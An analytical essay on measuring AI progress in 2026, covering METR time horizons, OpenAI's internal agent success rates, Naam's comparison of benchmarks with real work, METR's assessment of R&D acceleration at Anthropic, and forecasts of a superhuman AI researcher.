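Epoch also suggests finding an unusual test that developers haven't trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is hard for outsiders, who don't know what was in the training data. ARC-AGI-3 came close to being such a test in May 2026, when models that did well on many other benchmarks scored below 1% on its games. Later models have scored far higher, which could reflect either a general ability that extends to a new field or practice on similar games.

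The recent acceleration in programming and mathematics looks more like the contingent world. Epoch AI did not find a similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that models complete without external tools and that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. However, Epoch has only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out an acceleration there.

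### Tasks that need judgement

Work that needs judgement is a harder test of whether gains spread. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a separate, open-ended research task, it judged poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most.

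METR has since used both kinds of task together. Its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 included a limited-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, where the result is a number, and Sunlight, in which an agent researches an open question and writes a report (METR, 2026). When METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2, it called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but only on verifiable tasks. It based that judgement mainly on the training contest and on information from Anthropic, which also had the chance to edit METR's text.

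METR's fullest comparison is its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks, and METR's time horizons were still lengthening quickly. Models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but remained weaker on them.

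In one of these tasks, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers graded the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. But the article also says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being useful.

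If none of a model's designs are useful, the model seems more likely to lack the ability than to be unreliable, but a few failures can't prove it. Tests of judgement will usually involve fewer attempts than coding tests, because someone at METR has to read every design, while a program can run thousands of attempts at a coding task overnight.

Another task uses Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a collection of arguments that experts have rated. A model rates the same arguments, and it scores higher the closer its ratings are to the experts'. METR (2026) also gave this task to Opus 5.5 before the model's release. In the November results, models did worse than people on this kind of task too.

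Fields where AI models are strong may differ from those where they are weak in more than how easily a computer can check the answers. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* searched records of METR's tasks for simple properties that would explain why agents do so much better on some than on others. It found little or no support for any explanation it tried, which it attributes mostly to the limits of the data and the method.

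### Todd's argument that the weaker skills are catching up

Todd (2026) replies in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. METR's results are compatible with this because they show how good models are now, while Todd writes mainly about how fast they are improving.

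His best evidence comes from LMCA, which contains over a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Scores have risen steadily for three years. If the trend since 2023 continues, they will match those of human experts in the first half of 2028. He also cites a benchmark of research taste, in which a model designs experiments to find, for example, the best way to adapt another model to a task. A model with better taste needs less computing power to get the same result. Scores on this benchmark began to rise faster around the start of 2026.

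Both tests reduce judgement to a number. LMCA compares a model's answers with the experts' ratings, and the research benchmark measures computing power. Neither tests whether a model can decide which question deserves a year of work. Researchers can't build a benchmark without a way to score the answers, so evidence of progress on judgement will tend to come from the parts that are easiest to check. Rating someone else's argument is also easier to test than thinking of a good new one.

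Todd would answer that checkability is a matter of degree. A developer can still train a model on work that takes weeks to evaluate, but each round of feedback takes longer and costs more. He also expects skills learned on checkable tasks to carry over to others. If the first argument is right, progress will probably continue even if gains hardly spread, as long as companies keep paying for feedback in each field. The second argument depends on skills generalizing across tasks, which the statistics of benchmark scores could not establish.

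In law, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in Harvey's benchmark of realistic legal work in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Todd links the two figures to different versions of the benchmark, so the comparison is rough. The rise could also come largely from reliability. If a task had 50 separate requirements, meeting each one 96.4% of the time instead of 90% would raise success on the whole task from 0.5% to 16%. Todd's finance example is more clearly about reliability. He writes that a year ago models made too many spreadsheet errors to be useful, and that now they can often produce a useful projection on the first attempt.

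His evidence on writing is mixed. In a New York Times quiz, readers preferred AI text to passages by famous authors more than half the time. About 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, but they bring in only about 10% of revenue, so on average they earn less than half as much as other books. Sales also depend on price, marketing and the number of titles, and readers may not know how a book was written. When people compare models' creative writing side by side, the best scores have risen steadily, but Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor. A new model can therefore be worse than the last at one kind of work, which is easier to explain if writing is partly a separate ability.

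Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Together, his examples are strong evidence that AI is improving at more than mathematics and programming. They are weaker evidence that a single general ability explains the gains, because developers also have commercial reasons to train models for law, finance and writing.

### New results in mathematics and algorithms

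Models have gone beyond earlier human work most clearly in mathematics. The logic problem 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method would need at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed number *c* above zero. Computer scientists had based many other results on this assumption.

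In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. In 2^o(*n*), the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. For example, if it grew like the square root of *n*, it would be 100 instead of 10,000 for a problem with 10,000 variables. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), so people could follow and improve the idea after a model had found it.

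Such a result shows that a model can reach something no person had reached, but it shows much less about how dependably the model works. A model that finds a proof on only one attempt in 1,000 will almost certainly find it at least once in 5,000 independent attempts. OpenAI's proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so software can discard failed attempts with almost no effort. Lean can also reject a faulty step while the model is still working, so the model can try to fix it. A published proof doesn't show how many attempts failed, or how many other problems the same model tried and failed to solve.

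Greater reliability may still have contributed to the discovery. A long proof can consist of steps that earlier models could each do some of the time, and a model that makes fewer mistakes can explore further before it goes wrong. But a proof also requires finding the right steps to combine, and doing familiar steps more carefully would not usually be enough for that. These discoveries are among the results from recent models that are hardest to explain by reliability alone.

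GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at puzzle games even after proving a famous conjecture, so success at one kind of task doesn't show that the ability spreads to others. Making many attempts and keeping the best also works far less well when the reviewer makes mistakes. If a model is right once in 1,000 attempts and a reviewer wrongly approves 1% of the bad answers, only about one in 11 approved answers will be correct, even if the reviewer never rejects a good one. A reviewer of legal strategies or research plans who was wrong only 1% of the time would be exceptionally good.

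## How dependable models are in real research work

A company's records of its daily work can include failures that a published proof leaves out. OpenAI's researchers now hand many of their tasks to coding agents. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the agents finish such tasks without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results for two lengths of task.

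| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In seven months, agents' success doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. They still failed or needed help on more than half of the tasks in each group.

In September OpenAI had said it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both reports can be true, because an agent that can do a task may still fail at it more than half the time.

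### How OpenAI judges success

OpenAI described an earlier version of its method in September. An AI agent classified the tasks that researchers had given to coding agents as successes or failures, and OpenAI grouped them by the estimated time a person would have needed. The analysis left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and the graph of success over time left out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

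Leaving out uncertain cases can distort the success rate a lot. If the classifier can't decide about 30 tasks in 100 and counts 46% of the other 70 as successes, there are about 32 known successes, and the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The time estimates can also be wrong. METR timed people on most of its original tasks, but OpenAI estimates how long its tasks would take. If a task it puts at three hours would really take one, its agents will look more capable than they are.

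In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. The November figures include only tasks that agents finished alone, so the share completed successfully, with or without human help, was probably a good deal higher.

OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. Success rates differ widely between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, raising the share of monitoring from 20% to 60% would lift the overall success rate from 36% to 57% with no change in the model.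 Monitoring was one of the uses that had grown notably by August, but researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would have lowered the success rate.

Monitoring may be easier partly because many checks find nothing wrong, so an agent succeeds by reporting that there is no problem. Inference code has to be fast as well as correct, and it has to work with company software that a model may never have seen elsewhere. But the 25% success rate doesn't show whether the agents are unreliable or lack ability. They might complete almost any of these tasks one time in four, or always complete the easiest quarter and never the rest.

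OpenAI's researchers gave a similarly mixed account when the company interviewed them. They complained of "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment, and they credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. An agent can evidently be valuable to experts who check its work, even if it fails more often than it succeeds.

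Simple mistakes can also spoil the most advanced work models can do. On October 6, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. It withdrew the three because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

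Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that records like these contradict forecasts based on benchmarks. He compares two estimates of the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. One comes from the companies' internal data. For the other, he uses the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to estimate the task length that METR's tests would give. The benchmark estimate is 33 times as long as the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, which has begun to publish similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

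Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the most advanced models as of September 1. This is 133 times his central figure for OpenAI and 177 times his figure for Google, so the internal horizons must be about 12 and 9 minutes. If he used the same two figures throughout, the benchmark estimates for the companies' own models were between six and seven hours.

The smaller ratios are sounder. In METR's November tests, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models at 50% success. METR's 80% horizons were originally a sixth to a quarter as long as its 50% horizons, so the matching 80% horizon would be between four and a half and seven hours. That agrees with Naam's estimates for the companies' own models and makes 26.7 hours at 80% look too long, at least for a public model.

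Naam adds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. The next table gives the results of a rough check, which fits a METR-style curve to OpenAI's two success rates for March and another to its two for October. It assumes that typical tasks in the two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
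| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are very uncertain because they extend the curve far below the shortest tasks in the data, which take two hours, but October's is close to Naam's 12 minutes. It had barely grown since March, while the 50% horizon had grown 2.6-fold over the same period, slightly more than it would have at the 182-day doubling time that Ward and colleagues used for METR's software tasks. Whether progress on real work lags behind the benchmark trend therefore depends heavily on the success rate chosen. As METR has warned about its own curves, an 80% horizon can stay short simply because a model has improved most on longer tasks.

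Success rates also fell more slowly with task length than they would if every stretch of work carried the same risk. In that case, an agent that finished 46% of tasks of one length would finish 21% of tasks twice as long, but OpenAI's agents finished 35%. Many of their failures therefore seem to have little to do with length. Some tasks may have been much harder than others of the same length, or the agent may have lacked something it needed from the start.

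### Three objections to the comparison

Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure. Converting an index score into a time horizon adds error, which may affect his figure for the most advanced models. But METR's own measurements suggest a similar horizon for the companies' models, so a different index would probably not remove a gap of more than thirtyfold.

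Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors. Such a lead could matter for claims about AI in general, but it could not explain the gap at OpenAI or Google, because Naam's smaller ratios compare those companies' models with the same models' benchmark scores. Naam notes that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's and calls on it to do so.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a bug that doesn't exist, whereas benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. Even a modest share of them can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose a model has a constant hazard rate and a 50% horizon of 20 hours on possible tasks. Its 80% horizon on those tasks is then about six and a half hours.

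| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 10% | 17 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 15% | 15 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 19% | 14 hours | 22 minutes |
| 20% | 14 hours | None |

If slightly more than 19% of tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would fall to OpenAI's figure of 12 minutes, even though the model would be as good as before. But the model would still complete about 73% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 66% of the longer ones, while OpenAI's agents completed 46% and 35%. Impossible tasks could explain those lower rates only if they made up around half of everything the researchers delegated, which is hard to believe. So impossible tasks could account for most of Naam's ratio but not for most of the failures.

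Naam attributes much of the gap to benchmark design. A program has to be able to mark each answer right or wrong, so benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over the messier ones in everyday work. He credits METR with recognising the problem and trying to fix it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence about Anthropic concerns clear-cut tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

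METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR mainly used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR's best estimate was that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

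When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could still fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule that out.

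METR guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training is not the explanation. But the 80% figure does not come from a controlled experiment, and METR calls it substantially uncertain.

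Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out. The redacted evidence might not settle the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

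An earlier disclosure gives some reason to want the full record. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

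METR estimated how fast scores on well-specified tasks are rising at one company, while Naam looked at how often agents finish ordinary work at two others, so their findings don't contradict each other. News reports could easily blur this difference. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which sounds broader than a finding about well-specified tasks. The faster progress could also be in new abilities, reliability or both.

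Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad request, with a person supervising. In one example, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It doesn't measure how often the work succeeds, though people would be unlikely to entrust so much work to a model that usually failed.

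### Records that could explain the gap

An agent that does well on benchmarks could fail at real work for several reasons. It may be unreliable and fail at a task it often completes. It may lack context that every colleague has, such as why the team abandoned last month's approach. The request may be too vague, or the task may be beyond the agent's ability. A success rate of 46% could result from any mixture of these.

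Running each task a second time would start to show whether the agent keeps failing the same ones. Both attempts would succeed on about 21% of tasks if every task had the same 46% chance of success, and on 46% if the agent always failed the same tasks. The company would have to restore the code, data and permissions to what they were when the researcher made the request, because otherwise the second attempt would be a different task.

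Repeating a task can't separate the other causes of failure, because an agent that lacks a password will fail every time, just like one that lacks the skill. When a task fails on every attempt, researchers could change one thing at a time to find the cause.

| What happens to the failed task | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Some repeat attempts succeed | Unreliability |
| It succeeds once the agent has the team's documents and messages | Missing context |
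| It succeeds after the researcher states exactly what counts as finished | Vague instructions |
| The agent still fails, but a person with the same material succeeds | Lack of ability |
| The person fails too | An impossible or very hard task |

Researchers would have to avoid giving away the method when they clarify a request. In Agarwal and Jain's server test, a single rule turned three failures out of three into three successes. A clearer request that happened to contain such a hint would make a gap in the agent's knowledge look like a fault in the instructions.

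The human comparison also needs to be realistic. A new employee given the same written request might fail too, and would normally ask a question first. OpenAI requires a success to be unaided, so an agent could be marked down for asking a question if the answer counts as someone stepping in, even when a good colleague would ask.

OpenAI may already hold some of the evidence in its records of human interventions. A researcher who types "you forgot to restart the job" is correcting a slip, while one who types "the data moved to the other cluster last week" is supplying context. "I meant the validation set" clarifies a vague request, and a suggestion to try a different algorithm may supply something the agent could not have worked out alone. Counting each kind of intervention by type of task, for each new model, would show which problems are becoming less common. OpenAI could also give its newest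 agents the same tasks that researchers delegated in March, so that changes in what researchers delegate don't distort the trend.

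## How forecasters separate reliability from ability

Forecasters outside the companies don't have such records, so most start from METR's time horizons. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon at 50% success was about an hour in March 2025. Public models have now reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

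A doubling every 3.6 months is roughly tenfold growth in a year. In METR's original trend, the horizon doubled every six or seven months, and METR extrapolated that to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. At the current pace, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to 167 hours around September 2027.

A model that finishes a month-long project only half the time is of limited use, so forecasters also want to know when success becomes dependable. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If so, dependable work arrives a fixed number of doublings after work that succeeds half the time. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, it is 2.3 doublings behind, or about eight months at the current pace. If it is a tenth as long, the delay is about a year. At the old pace of one doubling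 every seven months, these delays would be 16 and 23 months, so faster progress also shortens the wait for reliability if this assumption holds.

### What the gap between the two horizons can show

It is tempting to treat the 50% horizon as a measure of ability and the 80% horizon as a measure of reliability. Two horizons that lengthen together would then mean that both had improved, and a widening gap would mean that ability had run ahead. But METR reads both from one curve, so the ratio between them depends only on its steepness, β:

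80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

In the invented example below, a model starts with 80% success on one-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks, then improves at only one of the two lengths.

| | 1-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 20% | 4 hours | 1 hour | 0.25 |
| Better on short tasks | 90% | 20% | 5.5 hours | 1.9 hours | 0.34 |
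| Better on long tasks | 80% | 35% | 6.8 hours | 1 hour | 0.15 |

The ratio shows which lengths improved, but not whether the model learned to do more of those tasks or just made fewer slips on them. If the odds of success rise by the same factor at both lengths, the ratio stays at 0.25, whatever the cause. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* similarly describes such horizons as compact summaries of one benchmark, not measurements of a mechanism.

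The ratio also depends on how the analyst fits the curve. METR examined this in March 2026, after correcting its fitting mistake. Its curve assumes that a strong model almost never fails a very short task. When a model does fail some, the whole fitted curve becomes flatter, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. The task set also contained nothing longer than 30 hours, so little data constrained the curve for long tasks.

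METR tested this by treating Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results are strictly better than its real ones, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The table compares this with other ways of analysing the same model.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12 hours | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
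| Success on all tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours | just over 2 hours | over 0.2 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min | 0.12 |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.17 |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | 0.19 |

For recent models, using reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most of these results stayed within METR's confidence intervals, but only because the intervals are very wide. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Leaving out the public tasks shortened Opus 4.6's horizon by almost five hours, mainly because of its high scores on a few research-engineering tasks.

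METR also tested how well each method predicted results it had not seen, by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time. The version with one slope for every model did best. It gives every model the same ratio by construction, so its success suggests that most of the apparent differences in ratio between models are noise. For example, GPT-5's ratio was 0.18, and a few months later Claude Opus 4.5 had horizons of four hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. METR has too little data to conclude from these ratios that the newer model is much less reliable for its ability.

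### Whether an hour is a good unit of difficulty

Errors in the human timings also affect the horizon. METR estimates that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. These errors mix easier and harder tasks at each length, which tends to flatten the curve.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through to the final results. METR's times come only from people who succeeded, but someone who fails after six hours also provides evidence that the task is long. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that lengthens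 all the task times by the same factor also lengthens every model's horizon by that factor. The doubling time could still be distorted if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but testing this would require data that METR hasn't published.

The pace of growth is therefore better established than the length of any one horizon. But a doubling may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and fitted a spline, a flexible curve, to 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes but climbs fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus much easier than going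 from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This mostly changes the estimates for models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between two and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. A forecaster who counts doublings gives the GPT-4-era models too much credit for crossing the flat stretch. Later models have doubled their horizons faster on a steeper part of the scale, so the recent speed-up may be greater than it appears from the doubling times. But Lewis's objection to the Epoch index also applies to the new difficulty scale, since equal steps on it may not be equal improvements.

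Nguyen and Fithian also looked at repeated runs. If success depended only on a model's curve and the length of the task, and each attempt were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so success depends on the particular task a good deal more than its length alone would suggest. Random slips that are equally likely on all tasks of the same length can't explain this. Gaps in ability could, but so could a broken task or a missing tool.

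Better data would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers adding 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having just two people complete each one would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

### Comparing models with people

A fixed success rate may also be the wrong standard for judging whether AI has reached human level. The people METR timed completed about 22% of its longest tasks, according to the curve fitted to their results. If that curve continued to month-long tasks, they would complete about 3%. A model with a 50% horizon of one month would therefore be far more dependable than those people on month-long tasks.

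An alternative is to find the longest task on which a model is still more likely to succeed than a person. If *h* and β describe the model's curve, and *h*ₚ and βₚ describe the human one, the two curves cross at a length *t* given by:

ln *t* = (β ln *h* − βₚ ln *h*ₚ) ÷ (β − βₚ)

GPT-5 was ahead of METR's human testers on tasks of up to about four and a half hours, twice its 50% horizon. As the model's slope approaches the humans' slope, the task length at which the humans overtake the model grows without limit. If the slopes are equal, a model can be ahead at every length while its 50% horizon is still only a few hours.

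The result is extremely sensitive to assumptions about human performance. For Claude Opus 4.5, the curves crossed at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If people with better incentives had done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the curves would have crossed at 36 minutes. That assumption is plausible, because METR's testers had reasons to give up early. Comparing the curves is a better way to frame the question than using a fixed threshold, but the answer depends on two slopes that the data can barely determine.

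### Two forecasts that events overtook

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check. Developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and he thought this might produce a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was two hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt (2025) concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress was somewhat faster than before but had not made any very large jumps. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically.

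At 135 days per doubling, time horizons would have grown from GPT-5's level to eight hours by April 2026. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February, though its correction for errors in task lengths lowers that to just under eight. So models reached the level Greenblatt had considered possible about six months later than he had thought they might, but somewhat earlier than his revised pace implied.

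On January 14, 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. Continuing the trend since 2019 would have produced a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because growth seemed to have sped up recently. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Despite that wide interval, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she already considered her forecast much too conservative.

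Part of her reason was how Opus 4.6 did on the 19 software tasks in the set that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra reports that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. Unreliability was therefore a bigger obstacle on these tasks than complete inability, since the model had mixed results on ten and failed every attempt on only five. Across all models and tasks, by contrast, 83% of results were unanimous. Cotra thought it no longer plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress.

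The November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original median. Taken at face value, it means the best public models still fail about half of the 24-hour tasks, so her correction in March went too far. The comparison is rough, because METR had added harder tasks in the meantime and the companies have stronger models they haven't released. But Cotra's experience shows that one new model should move a forecast only a little when the interval around that model's estimate spans a factor of 12.

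Time horizons have kept growing fast for longer than some expected. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written in early 2026, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing spending. Horizons were still growing about tenfold a year in November.

### Whether human-level AI would have an unlimited horizon

Greenblatt and Cotra could discuss the next year without saying what makes long tasks difficult. Longer forecasts have to take a position on it. The timelines model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario AI 2027, depends heavily on one setting, *d*. In a simplified version, each doubling of the coding horizon takes *d* times as long as the one before. If the next doubling takes *T* months and *d* is below 1, an unlimited number of doublings takes only:

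*T* ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *T* at 3.6 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months if *d* is 0.92, after 24 months if *d* is 0.85, and never if *d* is 1. The full model is more complicated but just as sensitive to *d*. In the version from the start of 2026, changing *d* from 0.92 to 1 moved the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045.

The argument for a *d* below 1 starts with human-level AI, which should complete any task a person can, however long, and probably more than 80% of the time. Its 80% horizon would then be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must speed up at some point to get there. METR calls this a good argument but says there is little data on how sharply.

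The argument assumes that models fail long tasks because the tasks are too hard for them. If they fail because every hour of work carries a small risk of an unrepaired error, more intelligence won't make the horizon infinite unless it removes that risk entirely. Making these errors a thousand times rarer would only make the horizon a thousand times longer. Even in the hazard-rate models where the risk falls during a task, success eventually drops to zero. To prevent that, better repair would have to make the risk fall faster than those models allow, and Zhao found no clear sign in METR's repeated runs that it falls at all. So steady exponential growth is the more natural forecast if reliability limits models, while growth should accelerate if ability is the limit.

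METR's tasks can't settle whether models are becoming more reliable or more intelligent, because its longer tasks are usually harder too. One task that takes a few seconds is to identify which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-processor code that makes a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster. METR deliberately leaves out long tasks that are easy to divide. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

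It is also unclear whether people have unlimited horizons. METR's testers did worse as tasks got longer, and people on projects that last months get help from managers and colleagues, who catch some of their mistakes. None of the tasks METR had in January involved such help, so it couldn't say whether an AI with a three-year horizon would work alone for three years or need the usual feedback. With a competent weekly review, an AI that was dependable for a week at a time might be enough for a long project.

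The trend is consistent with both views. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fit the data much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. Since then the doubling time has fallen from about 210 days to about 110, as expected if *d* is below 1. But more reinforcement learning and more help from AI in research could equally have caused the drop.

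### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

The AI 2027 scenario assumed that growth would accelerate, and for a while the 80% horizon seemed to refute it. The scenario's curve reached about four hours at the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out with a horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter in tdko's thread called this strong evidence against the curve. The commenter was right about the horizon, since Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes in November 2025. The scenario's horizons are also more than 100 times as long as those Naam derives from OpenAI's and Google's internal work.

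But the scenario was mainly about AI speeding up AI research, and its timeline for that now looks too slow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model, with settings chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%.

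They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The term roughly means AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could have only one or the other. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

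| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's work that AI leads | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growing benefit from each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
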